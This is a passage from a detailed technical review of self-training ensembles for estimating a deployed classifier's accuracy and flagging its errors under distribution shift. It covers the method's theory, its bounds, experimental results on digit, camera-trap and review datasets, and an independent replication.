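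Random initialisation does not adapt the networks to the target data before they have pseudo-labels. It relies mainly on the networks disagreeing with each other where f is wrong, so it suits photos that are hard to relate to the source data. But if the target photos are just blurred versions of the source photos, networks trained only on sharp photos may all make the same mistakes as f, even though an adapted network could have recognised the objects.

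### Building the ensemble with representation matching

The second version uses representation matching to make the models more accurate on the target data. It starts from a single network, trained with DANN on the labelled source photos and the unlabelled target photos. In each round, this network trains for N epochs to minimise

average loss on D + γ × average loss on R + α × distance between source and target features.

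The method saves a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*, after each epoch, and the N checkpoints form the ensemble. The distance is the one DANN reduces, and α is the weight on matching in the training.

This version suits target data that differ from the source in ways a network can learn to ignore, such as blur or a new background. It is less clear that its models will disagree on photos they can't classify correctly, because Fort and colleagues found that checkpoints from one run give largely similar answers. Chen and colleagues report that their checkpoints did differ on the photos f got wrong. Both findings can be true, since checkpoints may agree on most photos and still differ on the hardest ones. But matching too strongly restricts the network and makes the checkpoints more alike.

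Matching can also make the models misclassify photos that f gets right, which causes false alarms. This is a particular risk when the class frequencies change, because the features can then match only if the models represent some photos from the class that has become more common like photos from another class.

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues proved in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) that, for two classes, a network with perfect source accuracy and perfectly matched features has a target error at least as large as the change in class frequency. If the share of empty photos rises from 35% at the old cameras to 70% at a windy site, such a network is wrong on at least 35% of the new photos. Using it as the check model would give an estimated accuracy for f of at most 65%, even if f were right on every new photo.

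Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, proved a bound that also covers imperfect networks and any number of classes, extending a two-class result from *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). The bound says that

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (√difference in class frequencies − √difference in features)²,

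as long as the first difference is at least as large as the second. Both differences are Jensen–Shannon divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Better matching makes the second difference smaller, which *raises* the minimum error. In the windy-site example, the minimum is below 5% even with perfect matching, so this bound is much weaker than the 35% above, but it does not require a perfect source accuracy.

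Researchers have proposed several remedies. Wu and colleagues no longer require the two sets of features to be equally distributed and only limit how much more common any feature can be in the target than in the source. A class can then become more frequent without forcing the network to misclassify part of it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the new class frequencies from the network's predictions and reweight the source data before matching. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for changes in class frequency, tests a similar correction. Popular adaptation methods often did better than a network trained only on source data when class frequencies were stable, but worse when the frequencies changed severely. Balancing the classes during training and reweighting the final classifier gave significantly better results than the source-only network.

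Chen and colleagues used the original DANN distance, without these corrections. They recommend random initialisation for camera traps, where class frequencies change. In their experiments, it gave the better accuracy estimates for camera traps. An ecologist choosing between the two versions therefore needs some idea of how the new site differs from the old ones.

### Ordinary self-training

The training objective for random initialisation looks almost the same as that for ordinary self-training. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the ordinary method as minimising the loss on labelled data plus a weighted loss on pseudo-labelled data, with a penalty on large model weights. The two methods differ in which photos get a pseudo-label and what the pseudo-label is for.

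Ordinary self-training aims to produce an accurate classifier. It pseudo-labels the photos on which the current classifier is most confident and repeats this until no suitable photos remain. In the version in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2023), each pseudo-labelled photo moves permanently from the unlabelled set to the training set. A confident mistake therefore stays in the training data and can cause further mistakes, which Amini and colleagues describe as a snowball effect. Joo and Klabjan (2024) note that ordinary self-training often falls short under distribution shift because the gap between confidence and accuracy widens.

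The self-training ensemble gives pseudo-labels only to the photos on which it disagrees with f, regardless of how confident its models are. The main purpose of a pseudo-label is to identify an error by f, so it can be useful even if it is also wrong, as with the aardvark. Correct pseudo-labels are still better, because they can help the models find similar errors. With only two classes, the pseudo-label must be the answer f did not give, so it is correct exactly when f is wrong.

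If the ensemble wrongly flags a group of similar photos, training on their pseudo-labels may still lead it to flag more of the same kind. Rebuilding R in every round lets the ensemble drop false alarms, but does not guarantee that it will.

### Disagreeing only where the ensemble has found an error

Proxy risk also trains a check model to disagree with f, but it encourages disagreement on every target photo. In the example, it would push the check model away from f's correct answers on photos 1 to 5, limited only by the constraints on source error and feature mismatch. The self-training ensemble does not encourage disagreement on those photos because it has not flagged them.

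The two methods also encourage different kinds of disagreement. On photo 7, where f answers "empty", proxy risk rewards a check model equally for "impala" and "zebra", while the self-training ensemble trains its models to answer "impala". Chen and colleagues argue that this more specific target can make the models more accurate. In the example, it lets them recognise the impala in photo 9. A model trained to answer "zebra" on photo 7 might also have disagreed with f on photo 9, but that training would not have helped it recognise impalas in grass.

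Proxy risk has one advantage over the self-training ensemble. It pushes the check model to disagree with f on photo 10 too, which might expose that error if some allowed network does not rely on the waterhole. The ensemble must find some errors without help before it can learn from them.

### Settings, cost and requirements

Chen and colleagues used five rounds, five models and a weight γ of 0.1, except on a set of Amazon product reviews, where they used 20 models. More rounds and more models tended to improve the results but required more computation, so five of each was a compromise. They set the matching weight α to 0.1 or 1, depending on the dataset.

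The effect of γ depends on the relative sizes of the source and target sets. Chen and colleagues drew training examples at random from the source data and the flagged images together, then multiplied the loss on the flagged ones by a γ of 0.1, so a small target set had very little influence. USPS, another set of handwritten digits, has only 2,007 target images, while MNIST has 60,000 source images. Even if the ensemble flagged every USPS image, they would carry no more weight than about 200 source images. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated each flagged USPS image ten times, which is equivalent to a γ of 1.

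Most of the computation goes into training the networks before the first round. On the camera-trap data, training f took 50 epochs. Random initialisation requires five such runs (250 epochs), plus one epoch for each of five networks in each of five rounds, for a total of 275 if the developer reuses the same starting networks in every round. Representation matching requires one run of 50 epochs and then five epochs in each of five rounds, for a total of 75. On the digits, DANN training took 100 epochs and ordinary training took 20, so both versions need 125. These counts understate the computation needed for matching, because each epoch also processes target photos. Chen and colleagues ran the experiments on consumer graphics cards (the NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti) and shrank the camera-trap photos to 64 × 64 pixels to save computation.

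This is far more work than calculating average confidence, which needs only the deployed model's output. Deng and colleagues object that many agreement-based methods need several models or changes to the network's design, which limits where developers can use them. They also object that some methods need a lot of computation because they rely on the training data. Both objections apply to self-training ensembles. A user cannot train the ensemble without the labelled source data, so the method cannot be used on many models that companies offer without their training data.

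The method uses only f's answers, so f can have any design, and the check models can have a different one. The representation-matching version, however, needs check models with separate layers for features and predictions.

The method also needs a batch of target photos to retrain on, so an ecologist could not use it to judge the first photo from a new camera. If the vegetation or the mix of animals later changed, the ecologist would need to run the rounds again on newer photos.

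## When is the self-training ensemble guaranteed to be right?

Chen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the estimation error of one version of the self-training ensemble. The limit is low if the ensemble's models rarely err on photos that f gets right, keep disagreeing with f on photos they have already flagged, and are either right or divided on f's errors that they have not yet flagged. On the six pairs of datasets where they measured these conditions, the estimates were much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. A user without labels also cannot check whether all three conditions hold.

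### The three conditions

Each condition concerns a rate, which can change from round to round:

- **ν** is how often a randomly chosen ensemble model is wrong on the photos that f gets right. It should be small.
- **γ** is how often a randomly chosen model agrees with f on the photos flagged in the previous round. It should also be small. (Chen and colleagues use the same letter for the training weight on pseudo-labels, which is a different quantity.)
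- **σ²**, the *diversity*, is how often two randomly chosen models disagree with each other on f's unflagged errors. It leaves out errors that at least a fraction 1 − ν of the models classify correctly, because the ensemble will flag those anyway. It should be large.

We can calculate them for the second round of the ten-photo example. Of the six photos that f gets right, only photo 6 receives wrong votes, from four of the five models, so ν is 0.8/6, or 13%. The flagged photos are 6, 7 and 8, and one of their 15 votes agrees with f, so γ is 1/15, or 7%. Photos 9 and 10 are the unflagged errors. On photo 9, four of the five models are right, so two models picked at random (possibly the same one twice) differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. On photo 10, all five models make the same mistake as f, so they never differ. Averaging the two probabilities gives a σ² of 16%.

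Chen and colleagues expect ν to be small because the ensemble learns from the same source data as f. They support this with standard error bounds for models trained on enough data. But those bounds apply to new data from the source distribution, so they do not show that ν stays small after a shift.

### The theorem

The theorem covers the version of the method that flags a photo when the share of models agreeing with f is below a cut-off τ. Let e be f's error rate on the target data. From here on, ν and γ are the highest values in any round, and σ² is the lowest. After enough rounds,

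estimation error ≤ the larger of A(1 − e) and εe,

where

A = ν / (1 − τ)

ε = (γ/τ) × (1 + A(1 − e)/e) / (σ²/4 − δ + γ/τ).

A limits the fraction of f's correct answers that the ensemble flags, and ε limits the fraction of f's errors that it misses. δ can be any number between 0 and σ²/4, and the method needs at most 1/δ rounds, rounded up. A smaller δ gives a tighter bound but may require more rounds. The cut-off must be above √(1 − ¾σ²) when ν is small, so a less diverse ensemble needs a higher cut-off.

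The bound uses the larger of the two terms because false alarms and missed errors cancel each other in an accuracy estimate. Error detection counts both as mistakes, so the theorem limits their total to the sum of the two terms, multiplied by the number of photos.

### Why the rounds make progress

Suppose f gets 300 of 1,000 photos wrong, ν and γ are both 1%, σ² is 40%, and the cut-off is 85%.

The ensemble raises a false alarm only if more than 15% of the models disagree with a correct answer. On average, 1% of the models disagree with a correct answer, so the ensemble can wrongly flag at most 1/15 of the 700 correct answers, or about 47 photos.

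A flagged photo loses its flag only if at least 85% of the new models agree with f. Averaged over the flagged photos, only 1% of the new models agree with f, so at most 1/85 of those photos, or about 1.2%, lose their flags in each round.

If nearly all the models classify one of f's errors correctly, they disagree with f and the ensemble flags the error. For the other errors, the proof relies on diversity, which is how often two random models disagree. If a share s of the models gives f's answer, two random models both give it with probability s², so models that often disagree with each other cannot nearly all agree with f. With a cut-off of 85% agreement with f, the ensemble flags any error on which two random models disagree more than 28% of the time. If diversity averages 40% over these errors, at least 17% of them exceed that 28% and are flagged. The theorem uses a simpler and lower figure,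 σ²/4, which is 10% here.

So the first round finds at least 30 of the 300 errors. As the flagged set grows, each round can drop more photos from it and has fewer errors left to add. In the worst case, the set stops growing when about 36 errors are still missed, with fewer than four photos entering and the same number leaving each round. The estimated accuracy is then between 65.3% and 73.6%, compared with a true accuracy of 70%.

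### What the measured values imply

Chen and colleagues measured the three rates for the representation-matching version of the method. Three of the dataset pairs contain handwritten digits, and the other three come from Office-31, a collection of images in 31 categories from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera. The team used ten models and three rounds for the digits, and 15 models and two rounds for Office-31. All values are percentages, and the first estimate was made before self-training.

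| Source → target | True accuracy | First estimate | Final estimate | ν | γ | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 27.2 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 3.15 | 0.57 | 26.54 |
| MNIST → USPS | 67.6 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 12.89 |
| MNIST-M → USPS | 60.0 | 69.8 | 64.3 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 24.57 |
| Amazon → DSLR | 76.3 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 6.16 | 1.92 | 15.61 |
| DSLR → Webcam | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 2.17 | 0.20 | 8.80 |
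| Amazon → Webcam | 73.0 | 74.3 | 70.6 | 11.11 | 0.29 | 14.67 |

Self-training reduced the average estimation error from 4.0 to 1.7 points. It helped on the four pairs where the first estimate was furthest off. On the other two it increased the error, from 0.1 to 0.9 points for DSLR → Webcam and from 1.4 to 2.4 points for Amazon → Webcam.

In another test on MNIST → MNIST-M, f was itself a vote of ten networks. The rates were similar (ν was 2.61%, γ was 0.59% and σ² was 28.94%), and the estimate was off by 0.09 points.

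Chen and colleagues did not publish the bounds that these measurements imply, so the next table gives new calculations made by putting their values into the theorem. The calculations use the lowest permitted cut-off and let δ approach zero to give the tightest bound. In each row, the theorem's bound is the larger of the two middle values, in percentage points.

| Source → target | Largest possible overestimate | Largest possible underestimate | Actual error |
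|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 7.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 too high |
| MNIST → USPS | 14.1 | 29.7 | 0.7 too high |
| MNIST-M → USPS | 27.0 | 26.2 | 4.2 too high |
| Amazon → DSLR | 34.9 | 77.9 | 1.8 too high |
| DSLR → Webcam | 5.7 | 62.0 | 0.9 too low |
| Amazon → Webcam | 13.2 | 143.2 | 2.4 too low |

The actual errors are roughly 6 to 70 times smaller than the limits. Only the limit for MNIST → MNIST-M is tight enough to be of much use. (The main text of the paper gives slightly different rates for this pair, which would raise the limit from 8.2 to 8.9 points.) The limit for Amazon → Webcam exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any estimate. The limit for Amazon → DSLR doesn't rule out any either, because even an ensemble that flagged every photo would be off by only 76.3 points.

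The main cause is low diversity. For DSLR → Webcam, σ² is 8.8%, so the cut-off must be above 96.6%. The ensemble then flags a photo when as few as 3.4% of its models disagree with f, and a small ν allows many false alarms. A is roughly 8ν/(3σ²), so the theorem is informative only when ν is much smaller than σ². For a model with 70% accuracy and an ensemble with 25% diversity, ν must be below 0.7% to guarantee an underestimate of less than 5 points. The lowest ν in the experiments was 2.17%.

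Chen and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case that formalises the intuition behind the method. The worst case requires the models' mistakes to fall in an unlucky pattern. For example, false alarms reach their maximum only if each wrongly flagged photo gets just enough wrong votes to be flagged.

### Where the theorem and the algorithm differ

The experiments used a vote, but the theorem requires a cut-off, and the two can flag very different images. A vote flags an image only when some other answer gets more votes than f's. For MNIST → MNIST-M, the lowest cut-off the theorem permits is 89.5% agreement with f, so two dissenting models out of ten are enough to flag an image. For each of the other five pairs, one is enough.

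Chen and colleagues tried explicit cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.4 on the digits and got results close to those of the vote. But the theorem requires a cut-off above 0.5, so these results do not show how the version it covers would perform.

Part of the proof still holds for the vote. f's answer loses only if at least half of the models disagree with it, so the vote can flag at most a fraction 2ν of f's correct answers. The estimate for MNIST → MNIST-M can therefore be at most 1.7 points too low. For Amazon → Webcam the limit is 16.2 points, which is still far better than 143.2.

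High diversity does not guarantee that a vote will find f's errors. If two of five models give f's answer and the other three each give a different one, two models picked at random with replacement differ 72% of the time, but f's answer still wins the vote. The theorem also does not limit how far the vote can *overestimate* accuracy.

The experiment also ran only three rounds, too few for the guarantee to apply. Reaching the 8.2-point limit for MNIST → MNIST-M could take about 106 rounds, and no choice of δ gives a guarantee in fewer than 16.

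**The corollary.** Chen and colleagues also give a simpler result for a cut-off of 3/4, in which the estimation error is at most the larger of

4ν(1 − e) and (16γ / 3σ²) × (e + 4ν(1 − e)).

With the ν and γ from MNIST → MNIST-M, this could give a limit of about 4 points. But it requires σ² to be above 7/12 (58.3%), and the highest measured value is 28.9%, from the test in which f was a vote of ten networks. No ensemble can meet this requirement with two classes, because two random models can disagree at most half the time. The corollary therefore cannot apply to classifying product reviews as positive or negative, one of the tasks on which Chen and colleagues tested the method.

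The paper's main text summarises the first term as ν instead of 4ν(1 − e). This makes the guarantee look stronger than it is whenever f is more than 25% accurate.

### Which conditions can a user check?

A user can measure γ without labels by counting how often the new models agree with f on the photos flagged in the previous round. A high γ is a sign that the ensemble is losing photos it had flagged. A low γ is weak evidence that the method works, because the models also train on pseudo-labels that differ from f's answers, so they can learn to disagree with f on false alarms as easily as on real errors.

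Measuring ν requires labels, because the user must know which photos f gets right. A user can see how often the models disagree on any photo, but σ² is their disagreement on f's unflagged errors, and finding those errors also requires labels. The average disagreement over all unflagged photos can't substitute for σ², because f may have classified most of those photos correctly.

Chen and colleagues also measured σ² on a narrower set of errors than the theorem uses. They included only unflagged errors where the ensemble's vote was wrong, while the theorem also includes errors where the vote was right by a small margin. Some of the samples were small. Webcam has 795 images, and f misclassified only about 32 of them after training on DSLR, so σ² there depends on even fewer images.

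Kirsch and Gal's objection to the disagreement equality also applies here, since anyone with enough labels to check the conditions could use those labels to measure accuracy directly. Chen and colleagues say that their theorem makes no explicit assumption about the target distribution, but one is implicit in ν and σ². Unlabelled data alone cannot determine a model's accuracy, so some such assumption is unavoidable, and a user cannot confirm all the conditions without labels.

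An accurate estimate does not show that the conditions held. On one camera-trap dataset, f was 34.0% accurate and the ensemble's vote was 24.5% accurate, so the vote was wrong on at least 28% of the photos that f got right. This means ν was at least 14%. The accuracy estimate was still within 3.8 points of f's true accuracy, because false alarms and missed errors partly cancelled.

Chen and colleagues also proved that if an ensemble is perfectly calibrated on the target data, the average share of its models that agree with f equals f's accuracy, however diverse the ensemble is. But checking that calibration also requires labels.

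### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

In the ten-photo example, f and all five models classify the wildebeest in photo 10 as a zebra. The ensemble also agrees with f on photos 1 to 5, where f is right. If the models are equally confident in all six cases, a user can't tell photo 10 from the others by looking at their answers. If many of f's errors are like this, σ² is close to zero and the guarantee fails without a visible sign.

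*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states the problem mathematically for panels of AI judges that score answers, measuring disagreement as the spread of scores around their average. An error common to all the judges moves the average but leaves the spread unchanged, so the scores cannot reveal it without outside evidence or further assumptions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe the same problem in pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true. Some shared errors can be detected because both models contradict themselves, for example by accepting both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models are wrong without contradicting themselves, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth.

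Shared errors are common because networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment with artificial data in which one feature was simple but noisy and the others were more complex but more reliable. Independently trained networks all used the simple feature and misclassified the same examples, so combining them did not help. When several features were equally simple, different networks relied on different ones, and the ensemble was more accurate than its members. Random starting points produce useful diversity only if the task can be solved in several equally easy ways using the source data. At a waterhole where the old cameras mostly photographed zebras, the background may be by far the easiest way to identify the animal.

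How the developer builds the ensemble also affects how often its networks make the same mistake. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) compared two kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10. One contained networks from different random starting points. The other contained closely related networks, made by blending the weights of two networks that had started from the same point. Two of the related networks gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of images. Using different starting points removed about half of these shared errors, but two networks still gave the same wrong answer on 10.5% of images.

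Adding more models does not solve the problem. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles in which each model's score combined the true signal, an ambiguity common to all the models, and the model's own noise. When a reviewer could check 10% of the cases, ranking cases by disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the ensemble's errors than ranking them by the entropy of its average prediction. In the setting where the models' own noise varied most between cases, the gap grew from 13 points with three models to 57 points with 50 models. Averaging over more models cancels their individual noise but not the ambiguity they share. Entropy did better in these simulations because shared ambiguity often makes the average prediction less confident. Entropy would not help with photo 10 if every model were confident that the photo shows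 a zebra.

One remedy is to train the models to rely on different patterns. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) tested this on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR photo. Ordinary networks used only the digit, whatever the random seed, network design or training settings. Training a collection of models to fit the data in different ways uncovered other patterns. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) similarly trains models that fit the source data but give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so that the ensemble is less certain about those inputs.

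Chen and colleagues' framework works with any method of building an ensemble, so a developer could use such models in it. These models should increase σ², but they may also disagree with f where f is right, which increases ν. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) also uses forced disagreement, as the basis of a critic-based bound on f's error. The bound can overestimate the error, but in exchange it should rarely be too low.

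## How accurate was the method in experiments, and which errors did it find?

In each of Chen and colleagues' five groups of tests, the self-training ensemble's accuracy estimates with representation matching were off by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. Its error detection was less reliable. The deployed model f had misclassified most of the handwritten digits that the ensemble flagged as errors, but it had correctly classified more than half of the flagged product reviews.

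### The 59 tests

Chen and colleagues used 59 pairs of source and target datasets:

- **Digits (12 pairs).** MNIST, MNIST-M, USPS and SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photos.
- **Office-31 (6 pairs).** Every pairing of its Amazon, webcam and DSLR images.
- **CIFAR10-C (19 pairs).** CIFAR-10 as the source, and 19 kinds of image corruption as the targets, all at the highest of five strengths.
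- **iWildCam (10 pairs).** Camera-trap photos from 245 locations as the source, and photos from 50 other locations as each target.
- **Amazon reviews (12 pairs).** Positive and negative reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 2,000 reviews of each product type.

The experiments used standard image networks with 34 or 50 layers as f for the photos, and smaller networks for the digits and reviews. A second round repeated the tests with an f of the same design as the check models. The figures below are for the standard networks unless stated otherwise.

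The experiments compared the method's accuracy estimates with f's average confidence, the average confidence of a ten-model ensemble, and proxy risk. The baselines for error detection were maximum softmax probability (MSP), Trust Score and proxy risk. The cut-offs for MSP and Trust Score were chosen on held-out source data so that the share of flagged examples equaled f's error rate.

### How close were the accuracy estimates?

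The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Group | Average confidence | Ensemble's average confidence | Proxy risk | Self-training, random initialisation | Self-training, representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR10-C | 35.3 | 23.7 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| iWildCam | 38.8 | 17.7 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
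| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 22.9 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Over all 59 pairs, this is 2.4 points for representation matching, 6.2 for proxy risk, 10.2 for random initialisation and 32.6 for average confidence. Average confidence tended to overestimate f's accuracy, and proxy risk tended to underestimate it.

The lead over proxy risk was large on the digits, CIFAR10-C and iWildCam, but less than half a point on Office-31 and the reviews. When f had the same design as the check models, the lead grew to 2.4 points on Office-31 and 1.5 points on the reviews. Representation matching also beat proxy risk on the digits for all six network designs that Chen and colleagues tried for f, with errors of 2.0 to 4.7 points, compared with 8.0 to 12.7 for proxy risk.

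Random initialisation did much worse than representation matching on the digits and CIFAR10-C, because its networks start out with no adaptation to the target images. Its worst case was a model trained on MNIST and deployed on SVHN, for which *CAME* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) lists an estimation error of 79.6 points, compared with 3.9 for representation matching. An error that large means f was right on at most about 20% of the images, while the ensemble agreed with it on about 80% or more. The ensemble can therefore have flagged at most about a quarter of f's mistakes, which left self-training with little to learn from.

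On iWildCam, random initialisation instead did better than representation matching, which is harmed by changing class frequencies. When f had the same design as the check models, random initialisation's average error was only 0.7 points.

### Good estimates from a less accurate ensemble

The ensemble does not have to be more accurate than f. The table shows results for six individual pairs, all with representation matching. The last column shows the F1 score from flagging every image, calculated from f's error rate.

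| Source → target | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of ensemble's vote | Estimation error (points) | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 27.2% | 94.0% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| MNIST → USPS | 67.6% | 92.5% | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| SVHN → USPS | 54.5% | 67.5% | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| iWildCam, target 1 | 46.4% | 39.7% | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| iWildCam, target 2 | 46.9% | 42.7% | 3.4 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
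| iWildCam, target 9 | 34.0% | 24.5% | 3.8 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

On MNIST-M, the ensemble detected f's errors by classifying the digits correctly. On the camera-trap photos, it was less accurate than f, so it must have detected many errors another way.

The published figures for target 9 allow a rough breakdown of the results. In every 100 photos, f got 66 wrong. The ensemble flagged 50 to 53 of these errors and missed the other 13 to 16. It also flagged 12 to 16 photos that f had classified correctly. These numbers are ranges because the estimate could have been too high or too low. The ensemble's vote named the right species for only 2 to 7 of the errors it caught. For the rest, it gave a different wrong answer from f's.

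This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation that diversity makes the method work on camera traps. But the ensemble flagged between a third and a half of f's correct answers, and the method doesn't guarantee that missed errors will offset so many false alarms at another site.

### Which errors did it flag?

The average F1 scores for error detection were as follows.

| Group | MSP | Trust Score | Proxy risk | Self-training, random initialisation | Self-training, representation matching |
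|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.467 | 0.496 | 0.844 | 0.698 | 0.881 |
| Office-31 | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.605 | 0.715 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR10-C | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.850 | 0.654 | 0.872 |
| iWildCam | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

Representation matching had the highest F1 score for error detection in every group, but its lead over proxy risk was often much smaller than in accuracy estimation. On CIFAR10-C, its estimation error was less than half that of proxy risk, but its F1 was only 0.872 compared with 0.850. On iWildCam, random initialisation gave better accuracy estimates than representation matching but did not find errors any better.

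The iWildCam scores overstate how well the ensemble detected errors, because f was wrong so often. On target 9, flagging every photo would have scored slightly higher than the ensemble did. The ensemble's flags were still somewhat informative, since f was wrong on 77% to 81% of the flagged photos, compared with 66% of all photos.

When a method flags as many inputs as f gets wrong, it has as many false alarms as missed errors, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. This is nearly the case for the SVHN → USPS pair, where f got about 914 of the 2,007 USPS test images wrong. The accuracy estimate was off by only 0.1 points, but an F1 of 0.79 means that the ensemble missed about 190 errors and raised about 190 false alarms.

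The reviews are a more serious case. The accuracy estimates were off by 1.8 points on average, so the number of flagged reviews was close to the number of errors. This makes the precision roughly equal to the F1 of 0.426, so f had classified about 57% of the flagged reviews correctly.

Even flagging every review would have given a higher F1. Average confidence overestimated f's accuracy by 29 points and cannot exceed 100%, so f was wrong on at least 29% of the reviews on average. With a 29% error rate, flagging every review gives an F1 of 0.45.

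Suppose f gets 600 of 2,000 reviews wrong, and the method flags 600 reviews with a precision of 0.43. Then f got 258 of the flagged reviews wrong and the other 342 right. A random 600 reviews would contain about 180 errors, so the flags are somewhat useful for choosing which reviews to label.

The flags should not be used to correct f automatically, because this would lower its accuracy from 70% to about 66%. With only two classes, correcting a flagged review means reversing f's answer, which would fix 258 wrong answers and make 342 right ones wrong. The ensemble's vote is f's answer reversed on every flagged review, so it has the same lower accuracy. A precision below one half also means that most of the final pseudo-labels were wrong.

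Replacing f's flagged answers with the ensemble's would have made the predictions much more accurate on MNIST-M, but less accurate on the reviews and the camera-trap photos. Someone who plans to act on the flags should first check a sample of them by hand.

### What do the ensemble and the extra rounds contribute?

Chen and colleagues tested the representation-matching version on the digits and CIFAR10-C, varying the number of models (one means no ensemble), the number of rounds (one means no self-training) and the weight on the pseudo-labels. F1 improved as they added models and rounds, and a wide range of weights gave good results.

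These tests covered only the two groups where representation matching worked best, so they do not show how much self-training contributes on camera traps, where the ensemble is less accurate than f, or on reviews, where most pseudo-labels are wrong.

On the digits, removing the step that maximises disagreement with f lowered proxy risk's F1 from 0.844 to 0.812, so most of its performance came from the domain-adapted check model itself. Using five check models instead of one raised F1 to 0.852 and lowered the estimation error from 8.5 to 8.1 points. The self-training ensemble had an F1 of 0.881 and an estimation error of 2.3 points, so its advantage over proxy risk cannot be explained just by its having more models.

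### How strong is this evidence?

The 59 pairs amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests because many share data. The 19 CIFAR10-C targets are corrupted copies of the same 10,000 photos. The ten iWildCam targets each draw on 50 of the same 79 locations, so any two share at least 21 locations. This overlap may partly explain the small spread of results on iWildCam.

Many of the datasets and networks are also small by today's standards. The camera-trap model correctly classified only 34% to 47% of the photos in the three targets listed above, whereas the *WILDS* network got more than 60% right at new cameras. Shrinking the photos probably contributed to the lower accuracy. These results do not show how well the method finds the rarer mistakes of a model good enough to deploy.

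The tests favour representation matching. Researchers designed MNIST-M and Office-31 to test domain adaptation, and image corruptions also suit representation matching. Only iWildCam has a large change in class frequencies.

Average confidence was a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues don't mention applying temperature scaling to it, and its error of 38.8 points on iWildCam mainly reflects the overconfidence of the model f. Baek and colleagues later used different networks and measured an error of 4.5 points for average confidence on camera-trap photos.

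The experiments also did not include two of the most relevant competitors. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) appeared a year later, and Jiang and colleagues' work on two-model disagreement appeared at about the same time. The MSP baseline used the same cut-off as ATC, but Chen and colleagues reported only the baseline's F1 score, not its implied accuracy estimate.

*CAME* puts all these methods in one table, where representation matching has an error of 2.2 points on CIFAR10-C and the better version of ATC has 4.2. The comparison is not controlled, because Peng and colleagues appear to have copied the self-training figures from the 2021 paper, which used different networks and only the strongest corruptions.

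### An independent re-run

There has been little independent replication. The main example is *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* by Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023). They reimplemented both self-training ensembles, along with proxy risk and two-model disagreement, and tested them on 63 pairs of image datasets, with ten separately trained models for each source dataset. The last column shows results for their own method, SF-DAP. All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

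| Group (pairs) | Two-model disagreement | Proxy risk | Self-training, random initialisation | Self-training, representation matching | SF-DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (6) | 27.8 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| Office-31 (6) | 9.8 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Office-Home (12) | 37.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| VisDA (1) | 29.3 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted (19) | 3.0 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
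| CIFAR-100, corrupted (19) | 6.3 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| All 63 pairs | 14.0 | 14.3 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Representation matching did almost exactly as well as in 2021 on Office-31 and corrupted CIFAR-10. It also did well on two datasets that Chen and colleagues had not used, Office-Home and VisDA. Office-Home has photos and drawings of 65 kinds of object, while VisDA has computer-generated source images and real photos as targets.

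The digit results did not replicate when Lee, Woo and colleagues tested the method. Its estimate was off by 28.1 points from MNIST to SVHN, where *CAME* lists 3.9, and by 22.0 points from USPS to SVHN. Lee, Woo and colleagues used different networks and training, and say that their higher errors may partly come from not knowing how best to tune the earlier methods. A user with no labels has the same difficulty, because they can't check which settings give an accurate estimate.

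The re-run also shows that representation matching is not always worth the extra computing time. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its error was less than a point lower than that of plain disagreement between two models, but it took five and a half minutes instead of 13 seconds once the networks had been trained. On Office-Home, however, representation matching was off by 3.7 points and plain disagreement by 37.5.

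Lee, Woo and colleagues did not test on camera-trap images or text, or measure error detection. The evidence for the F1 scores and the iWildCam results therefore still comes mainly from the original experiments.

### Methods that adapt the deployed model itself

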